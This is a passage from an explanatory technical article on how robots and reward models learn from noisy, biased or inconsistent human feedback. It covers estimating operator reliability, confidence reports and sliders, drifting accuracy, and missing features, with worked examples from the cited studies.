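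Yamagata and colleagues tested the method on a small Pac-Man board with eight simulated trainers, whose accuracies were spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9. Each trainer commented on a fifth of the program's actions. Over 2,000 games, the estimates of all eight trainers' accuracies converged to the true values. The program learned faster than it did without trainers, and faster than a version that assumed an accuracy of 0.8 for all eight. The simulated trainers made errors at the same rate everywhere on the board, so a single number described each of them well. A real trainer might be unreliable only in certain situations, and they suggest estimating accuracy separately for groups of situations.

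A factory robot has no game score to learn from. It can time its own trips, but it can't measure how much the operator minds it driving among pedestrians.

Other people's answers can replace the score. Suppose three operators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 answer the same questions, and the robot knows none of the right answers. Two operators with accuracies p and q agree with probability p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q), so the three pairs agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time. Only the true accuracies and a second set, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, fit those figures. To rule out the second set, the robot needs to assume only that the operators aren't all usually wrong, which is safer than assuming that none of them is. However, the calculation requires all three to share the same right answers, so an operator with unusual tastes would look unreliable.

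Researchers who train language models on human choices also estimate reliability and reward together. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) makes each person's rationality depend on information about that person, instead of fitting a separate number for each person. Rationality is positive for people who tend to choose the better response, but the model also allows for people who tend to choose the worse one.

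### Letting operators report their own doubt

An operator often knows when a question is hard. *Active Comparison Based Learning Incorporating User Uncertainty and Noise* (Holladay, Javdani and colleagues, 2016) introduced CLAUS, an algorithm that adds an "about equal" button to the usual two choices. CLAUS takes this answer to mean that the two options differ in cost by less than some amount ε. In the factory example, if ε is 6 seconds, answering "about equal" for the short and long routes places the pedestrian penalty between 1.2 and 1.8 seconds per metre. A forced choice would have indicated only whether the penalty was above or below 1.5, and would have done so unreliably.

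Operators will differ in how close two options must be before they press the "about equal" button. To handle this, Holladay and colleagues pair each candidate cost function with several values of the threshold, ε. The threshold is soft. The formula gives "about equal" its greatest weight when the costs are identical, 37% of that weight when they differ by ε, and 2% when they differ by 2ε. The robot asks questions that separate the cost functions and doesn't try to learn ε for its own sake.

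The researchers measured accuracy by asking people which of two lines was longer, because they already knew the cost function for that task. CLAUS needed fewer questions than methods that forced a choice, and was nearly as accurate. The study also compared two labels for the button, "About equal" and "I am not sure". These mean different things when people are asked for a preference, since an operator can be sure that two routes are equally good, or unsure which is better because the map is confusing. CLAUS treats both answers as evidence that the costs are close, which is wrong when the operator is unsure because of the map.

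A slider lets the operator report how strong a preference is. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), the slider runs from −1, a strong preference for one option, to 1, a strong preference for the other. The model assumes that the slider's position is proportional to the difference in reward, up to a threshold where the slider reaches its end. This threshold is a share of the largest possible difference. The share varies between people, and the robot infers it together with the reward weights. If the slider reaches its end at a difference of 20 seconds, an operator who moves it halfway towards the long factory route is reporting a difference of 10 seconds, which corresponds to a penalty of exactly 2 seconds per metre.

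Real operators don't place a slider that precisely, so the model adds bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation σ. In a simulated driving task with ten features and σ = 0.1, the slider beat a three-button interface (either option or "about equal") however the robot chose its questions. With information gain, the similarity between the learned and true weights after 20 questions rose from 0.77 to 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. (The paper's appendix lists 0.79 and 0.90 for the same comparison.)

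Wilde and colleagues then ran two studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which a robot arm served a drink. Each person answered ten questions per method and ten extra slider questions, with the sets in random order. The robot had to predict the answers to the extra questions.

| Measure, second study (14 people) | Slider | Three buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the ten extra answers (higher is better) | −28.8 | −46.0 |
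| Rating of the learned behaviour, out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Ease of use, out of 5 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

The robot predicted the extra answers significantly better after learning from the slider than from the buttons, but people found the buttons easier, and their ratings of the robot's behaviour did not differ significantly. If the scores use natural logarithms, guessing evenly among the slider's 21 positions would score −30.4. By that standard, the robot was barely better than chance at predicting exact positions after learning from the slider. After learning from the buttons, it was worse than chance because it was confident in wrong predictions. It may still have been good at predicting which option people preferred, but this measure doesn't test that separately.

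The noise in these studies was much larger than in the main simulation. Wilde and colleagues set σ to 0.35 for everyone, the value that best predicted the answers of three pilot participants. At that level, an operator who means to report 0.3 puts the slider on the wrong side of the centre about 16% of the time. The researchers suspect the high value means the model itself is inaccurate, and they suggest learning σ during the interaction. The robot can learn from a slider which choices are close, but it still needs a reliability parameter for the slider.

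### What one operator means by "confident"

In *Towards Uncertainty Unification* (2025), Peng, Chen and Driggs-Campbell asked operators to pick an option and then rate their confidence as "very confident", "confident", "uncertain" or "very uncertain". Each label has its own noise width u, and the probability of choosing the better option is Φ(d/u), where d is the difference in reward and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, an S-shape much like the logistic function. If d = 1, that probability is almost 100% with u = 0.1 and 63% with u = 3. A larger u works like a smaller β, so a hesitant answer separates the two estimated rewards less than a confident one does.

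By default, the method chooses the four widths so that a single "very confident" answer creates the largest possible gap between the two estimates, "confident" two thirds of it, "uncertain" one third, and "very uncertain" almost none. But people use the words differently, so the method can also calibrate the widths to each user:

1. The user sees a reward function, in this case a curve of how comfortable different room temperatures are, and treats it as their own preference.
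2. The user labels their confidence for 50 pairs of temperatures.
3. For each label, the software averages the differences in value between the two temperatures and expresses the result as a share of the curve's whole range.
4. It sets the label's width so that one such answer creates the same share of the largest possible gap.

If one person says "confident" when the values differ by half the range and another says it when they differ by a fifth, the same word will move the robot's estimates much further for the first person.

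In three simulated tasks, the correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.99, 0.97 and 0.88, compared with 0.91, 0.80 and 0.73 for the best competing method on each task. The comparison was uneven because the software derived the simulated users' confidence from the true differences in reward. The robot could therefore use their answers to infer how large each difference was, while the competing methods received only the choices.

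Eight people then tried the method on a new reward function, with 20 answers per trial. They gave the learned functions an average rating of 7.2 with calibration, 5.0 with the default widths and 5.5 when the robot didn't ask about confidence. The default widths improved measured accuracy, but the results varied a lot between people. In a task where a mobile robot fetched an apple, the ratings were 7.5, 6.5 and 5.3, in the same order. The calibrated version reached 8.6 when the robot could ask further questions, five at a time, until its uncertainty had fallen far enough.

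The calibration took 50 answers, two and a half times as many as a trial, so it is worthwhile only if the operator will use the robot repeatedly. Peng and colleagues warn that the method loses accuracy if people use the labels differently from one task to the next. It also has no benefit when an operator always answers "very confident".

The calibration measures how large a difference in value makes a person feel confident, but not whether their confident answers are right. An operator who misunderstands the map and is sure of every answer would get narrow noise widths, and the robot would give their mistakes more weight than another person's hesitant but correct answers. Self-reports are most useful for finding comparisons where the options are close in value, and the designer still needs one of the other methods to detect an operator who is confidently wrong.

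### Estimates that can change

An estimate made at the start of a session may be out of date by the end. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading breast scans, in which specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Practice, by contrast, improves accuracy. The experts in the RINAO trial were still new to the interface, so a test then would probably have underestimated how accurate they would become.

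A simple remedy is to give older evidence less weight. Yamagata and colleagues multiply the weight of past evidence by 0.98 at each update, so it halves after about 34 updates. Suppose a robot can check an operator's answers, and the operator is right on 90 of the first 100 and then, when tired, on 14 of the next 20. A plain average puts the accuracy at 0.87. With a factor of 0.98 the estimate is about 0.83, and with a factor of 0.9 it is about 0.72, close to the current rate of 0.7. But with a factor of 0.9 the estimate depends mainly on the last ten to twenty answers, so it would also vary by about 0.1 by chance alone.

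Mou and colleagues train a neural network to follow such changes. Their system decides whether a computer or a human expert should handle each case, and one of its inputs is whether the expert's last checked answer was correct. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, with simulated experts whose accuracy drifted, it outperformed a version that ignored time. The system receives the expert's results only for the cases it hands to the expert. If a robot built this way stops consulting a tired operator, it gets no new evidence that the operator has recovered, so it should still ask occasional questions.

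Sometimes an operator's standards change while their accuracy stays the same. *Pref-GUIDE*, a 2025 paper on using live human ratings to train programs, suggests that people reward a beginner for trying and later expect it to succeed, so the same behaviour can earn a good rating early on and a bad one later. A robot that tracks only reliability would treat the contradictory ratings as errors and lower its estimate of the operator's reliability, when it should give less weight to the old ratings.

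## What if the operator's errors are not random?

An operator wants a drone to stay off ridges because of the wind. The drone's map has a feature for tree cover but none for ridges, and the operator has no opinion about trees. The drone shows the operator ten pairs of places, each with one place on a ridge and one off it, and asks which to visit. The operator always picks the place off the ridge, which in eight of the ten pairs also has more trees because the ridges here are mostly bare.

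If the robot assumes p = 0.9 and considers only whether the operator likes or dislikes trees, these answers give odds of 9⁶, or about 530,000 to 1, that the operator likes them.

An operator who likes trees but slips at random on a fifth of the questions would also pick the more wooded place about eight times in ten. More answers help the robot learn that operator's preference, because the random slips cancel out, but with the ridge avoider they make the robot more confident in a preference that doesn't exist. Suppose the robot uses a noisy-rationality model, and the places in each pair differ by one unit of tree cover. For the ridge avoider, its estimate of β times the tree weight settles at 1.39, although the true tree weight is 0. The standard error falls from about 0.79 after 10 answers to 0.08 after 1,000.

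Repeating a single question can at least distinguish the ridge avoider from the tree lover. If the robot offers a wooded ridge and a bare meadow five times, the ridge avoider picks the meadow every time. If slips were independent, the tree lover would pick it all five times in only about one of 3,000 such sets. A robot that treats every surprising answer as a separate slip never makes this comparison, so it will send the drone to wooded ridges as soon as the drone flies somewhere that has them.

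RINAO's map includes tree canopy but not the peaks and ridges its experts cared about. Suppose an operator places "visit" points in wooded valleys only because they are not ridges, and every feature except canopy is close to 0 there. With RINAO's settings, and taking the second number in its priors as a variance, the most probable canopy weight rises from 0 to 1.5 after one point, 2.7 after five and 3.8 after twenty. Without the accuracy parameter it would reach 3.9 after twenty, so the parameter hardly helps. Ray and colleagues meant the parameter to cover unmodelled features as well as mistakes, but it mainly discounts points that conflict with the other evidence, and these points all agree. Ray and colleagues suggest adding elevation data to the map. An operator can also outline a ridge by hand, but first has to realise that the map lacks it.

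### A low β as a warning

A robot might detect that its features cannot explain an input. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, let the robot estimate β from the operator's inputs instead of fixing it beforehand. A high β fits if some set of reward weights makes the input look like a good choice. Otherwise only a low β fits, which the robot treats as a sign that the operator cares about something outside its model. The weights always have the same overall size so that the values of β are comparable.

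For demonstrations, the robot holds a joint belief over 19 sets of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. If only a β close to 0 can explain a demonstration, that demonstration barely changes the belief about the weights.

Pushes on a moving arm need a faster method. The robot works out the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, then compares it with the actual push:

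β = k / (2λ × (actual push² − smallest push²))

k is the number of dimensions in the push, and λ is a constant that reflects how much people dislike effort. Suppose the robot's only feature is the height of a cup above a table, and an effort of 10 straight down would have lowered the cup as far as the operator's push did. If the operator used an effort of 11, the squares of the two efforts differ by 21. If the operator was trying to turn the cup upright and used 20, the squares differ by 300, and β is about one-fourteenth as large. The robot uses earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew to convert β into a probability that its features explain the push. It then scales its usual change in the weights by roughly that probability.

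Bobu and colleagues first tested the idea on demonstrations from 12 people, who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people were asked to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right weights with a high β. When they were asked to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the robot's belief stayed spread over all the weights and β was low.

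The method failed when the researchers changed the starting position. Some paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred, with a high β, that the person was protecting the laptop. Distance from the laptop stood in for distance from the body, just as tree cover stood in for ridges. Other people ignored the laptop in their demonstrations, so β was lower when the robot combined all 12, but avoiding the laptop remained the leading explanation.

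The method can also raise a false alarm. When people had to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot's formula added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the ideal movement was to drop the cup to table height at once. A single natural demonstration therefore looked like noise, even though the robot had the right feature. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot identified the correct weights.

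In the main user study, another 12 people pushed the arm to correct it while it carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot had no feature for what they were correcting. Estimating β led to significantly lower regret than a fixed β in those tasks, but made no significant difference when the robot had the feature. When the robot estimated β, participants noticed fewer unwanted changes in its behaviour, but did not feel that it understood the task better or completed it more successfully. A robot that ignores a push avoids learning the wrong thing, but still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

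A low β can mean that the robot lacks a feature or that the operator's behaviour doesn't follow the Boltzmann model. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish the two, and a low β doesn't identify which feature is missing. They suggest that the robot could stop and ask for clarification, or discard the input. They also warn that a robot with many features can find weights to explain almost any single input, so it needs many varied inputs before a problem shows.

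Choices between two options are even harder to check than pushes. If the options differ on any known feature, either answer is the best choice under some set of weights, so a single answer never forces a low estimate of β. The drone in the ridge example would have to look for contradictions across many answers.

### Praise that depends on the learner

An operator's verdicts of "right" and "wrong" can vary systematically even if the operator's goal stays the same and the robot has every feature. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking through certain squares. After each step, the workers gave feedback on a slider from −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

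The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. On its first two trips it walked straight through the forbidden squares, took a safe detour, or took the best route, depending on the group. On the third trip every dog took the detour, and its first step was identical in all three groups. People whose dog had previously walked through the forbidden squares gave that step an average rating of 9.8, compared with −18.3 from those whose dog had already taken the detour and −10.8 from those whose dog had taken the best route.

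MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people judge an action by its advantage, which is how much better it is than what the learner usually does. In the factory example with the three routes, an operator who counts each metre among pedestrians as two seconds would judge the long route, with its reward of −90, as follows:

| Robot's usual route | Reward of that route | Advantage of the long route | Likely verdict |
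|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −100 | +10 | "Right" |
| Long | −90 | 0 | None |
| Middle | −84 | −6 | "Wrong" |

Advise, the algorithm that tallies verdicts, assumes that the operator's judgement of an action does not depend on the robot's current behaviour. Suppose the robot usually takes the short route at first, and the operator says "right" the six times it tries the long one. The robot later discovers the middle route, and the operator says "wrong" the next two times it takes the long one. The tally is +4, so with p = 0.8 Advise gives the long route a 99.6% probability of being good, although the operator now wants the middle one. A lower p would reduce that probability, but the tally would still favour the long route.

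MacGlashan and colleagues designed the COACH algorithm to use such feedback directly. It makes an action more likely after praise and less likely after criticism, in proportion to the rating, so new criticism takes effect without having to outweigh old praise. They used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours. COACH has no parameter for the operator's accuracy, so only small learning steps limit the effect of a mistaken rating.

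The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero, yet the participants who saw this behaviour gave the lowest average rating. They may have been punishing a lack of progress. The researchers had also told people how well trained their dog was, which may have strengthened the effect. In 2025, *Pref-GUIDE* suggested that live ratings of a learning program shift in a similar way.

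### Errors that depend on the options

A robot can also try to remove wrong answers before it learns from them. RIME, a method from 2024, trains a reward model on people's choices, sets aside answers that strongly contradict the model's current predictions, and reverses the answers that look most clearly wrong. The tests of RIME used errors that were equally likely on every question.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME on errors that depend on the options. A simulated teacher compared movements of simulated walking and running robots and gave wrong answers at a fixed overall rate, from 10% to 40%. The researchers varied which questions it got wrong. These are the average final scores for two of the robots when 30% of the answers were wrong:

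| Questions the teacher got wrong | Running cheetah | Two-legged walker |
|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 473 | 363 |
| Pairs of similar movements | 381 | 517 |
| Pairs with very different joint forces | 440 | 625 |
| Pairs the reward model found hardest to call | 182 | 498 |
| Pairs that were both similar and hard to call | 295 | 369 |

Errors can be especially damaging on questions where the reward model predicts no clear preference. These errors do not contradict anything the model has learned, so RIME is unlikely to reject them. Errors in comparing similar movements often do less harm, because confusing two nearly equal options gives the model little false information. Noisy rationality already accounts for errors between similar options.

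Li and colleagues compared eight kinds of patterned error with random error on three robots at each error rate. Patterned errors led to a lower average score in 83% of comparisons at a 10% error rate, 46% at 20%, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. Each average comes from only five runs, which varied widely, so many of the individual differences could be due to chance.

The paper also argues that methods without a filter often beat RIME. RIME failed to come first among four methods in 94% of the tests on the cheetah, 63% on the walker and 56% on a four-legged robot. But if all four were equally good, each would fail to come first 75% of the time, so by that standard RIME did badly only on the cheetah.

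Li and colleagues then replaced the simulated teacher with AI models that compared images. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the smallest model gave wrong answers 46% of the time, mostly on images that looked alike. The program that learned from it scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the errors were random and equally frequent (scores closer to zero are better). A robot that set p to this teacher's measured accuracy of 0.54 would give each answer a weight of 0.17, so it would almost ignore a useful teacher.

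For a larger model that was wrong 7% of the time, the result was the opposite, −158 with its answers and −22 with random errors. The researchers ran the larger models only once, so this reversal may be due to chance. They did not test human teachers, so their results don't show how often people make each kind of error.

### Asking about what the teaching left out

A person steering a robot arm may concentrate on a laptop and ignore how close the arm comes to someone nearby. A robot that treats the demonstrations as reliable learns that this distance seems not to matter, and has to unlearn that before it can learn anything useful. *Asking Smarter Questions* describes a way to find such neglected features and ask about them.

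The robot sorts its features into those the operator taught well, those the operator neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. It uses the variation in the demonstrations to separate the first two groups, and polls a language model ten times on whether each feature matters to the task. Before asking any questions, the robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and pulls the weights of the irrelevant ones towards zero. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about the neglected features, so selecting questions by information gain automatically favours questions about them.

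In simulations with eight candidate features, a robot using the edited belief chose movements with an average of 13.0% more reward after five questions, and 11.3% more after ten, than a robot that kept its original belief. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in a task where the simulated teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether a utensil pointed at them.

In the simulations with one neglected feature, telling the operator to focus on it helped at first, but performance declined as the questions continued. The answers gave the robot plenty of information about the neglected feature but none about how to balance it against the others.

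In the study with 12 people, editing the belief and explaining the question each improved the learned reward by about the same amount after ten questions, and doing both worked best. Explanations also reduced the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. However, the robot started with the correct list of neglected features, and its original demonstrations came from a simulated teacher. The study therefore tested the questions but not whether the robot could work out what to ask about.

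The method would not discover that ridges are missing from its list of features, because it can ask only about features already on the list. If an operator's demonstrated flights avoid ridges and therefore consistently pass over trees, the robot may even classify tree cover as well taught and keep its mistaken weight on that feature.

### Conflicting answers from different people

When several people answer, a contradiction may mean that they want different things. A single reward model has to average their wishes. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a neural network with four "experts", each of which calculates its own reward for a movement. The final reward is a weighted average of these, with weights that a component called the router calculates from the movement. An added penalty stops the router from relying on one expert for everything.

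The model learned a reward from the choices of 100 online annotators, and simulated robots trained with that reward were scored on how well they moved. With one expert, the model is identical to an earlier one called PrefMMT, and the average score on six walking and running tasks was 77.4. The average rose by 4.2 points with two experts and by another 2.7 with four. A version of RIME adapted to the same fixed set of choices scored 67.3.

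Yuan and colleagues also varied the number of annotators while keeping the number of answers the same. With 10 annotators, a model with one expert did about as well as a model with four, but with 100 annotators the four-expert model did clearly better. This fits the idea that the extra experts help when people disagree. On five robot-arm tasks with labels from 10 annotators, the four-expert model's lead was again small, at 74.6% success against 73.4%.

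Using four experts also made the model more resistant to random errors. When the researchers reversed an extra 30% of the answers, the four-expert model kept 88% of its original score and the single-expert model kept 74%. They suggest that the router sends corrupted answers to a general-purpose expert, but the router's only input is the movement, so it can't identify reversed answers. A simpler explanation may be that the model averages several experts.

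The paper's text explains why the single-expert model won on a medium-sized maze, but its results table shows that model losing 60.4 to 65.1.

The router's input also doesn't include who gave each answer. If half of the annotators prefer route A to route B and the other half prefer B to A, the model can only give each route a probability of one half. It can learn that people's standards vary with the kind of movement, but not that two people judge the same movement differently. For the same reason, it could not represent the factory operator who wants the long route on weekdays and the short one at weekends, unless the movements themselves differed between those days. A robot that serves particular people would need to record who answered and when.

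### How far a fitted noise parameter helps

The main argument for keeping a simple noise model is that a fitted parameter makes the robot rely less on biased inputs. Ghosal and colleagues found this with short-sighted operators, and Bobu and colleagues found it with missing features.

The ridge example shows how much protection to expect. Suppose ridges are only weakly linked to bare ground, so that the place off the ridge has more trees in six pairs out of ten. The table gives the odds for the false conclusion that the operator likes trees, both with p = 0.9 and with p set to the share of answers that this conclusion explains.

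| Answers that fit "likes trees" | Odds with p = 0.9 | Odds with fitted p |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 81 to 1 | 2.25 to 1 |
| 60 of 100 | 12 billion billion to 1 | 3,300 to 1 |
| 8 of 10 | 530,000 to 1 | 4,100 to 1 |
| 10 of 10 | 3.5 billion to 1 | unlimited |

When the correlation is weak and the operator has given few answers, fitting p keeps the robot close to its original belief, but more answers eventually lead it to the false conclusion anyway. If the off-ridge place has more trees in every pair, the operator appears perfectly accurate, and fitting p makes the robot even more confident in its mistake. Fitting p therefore protects against a bias only to the extent that the bias produces answers the robot's model can't explain.

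Fitting one p to all of an operator's answers can also make the robot discount reliable answers too heavily. The ridge avoider may answer every question about trails correctly, but with p = 0.6 the robot would discount those answers as much as the ones about trees. Estimating reliability separately for each input, as Bobu and colleagues do with pushes, reduces this problem.

A robot could also map the operator's answers that it failed to predict. Random slips would be scattered, while the unexpected answers of an operator who avoids wooded ridges would all involve those ridges. A person might then recognise at once which feature is missing from the robot's model.
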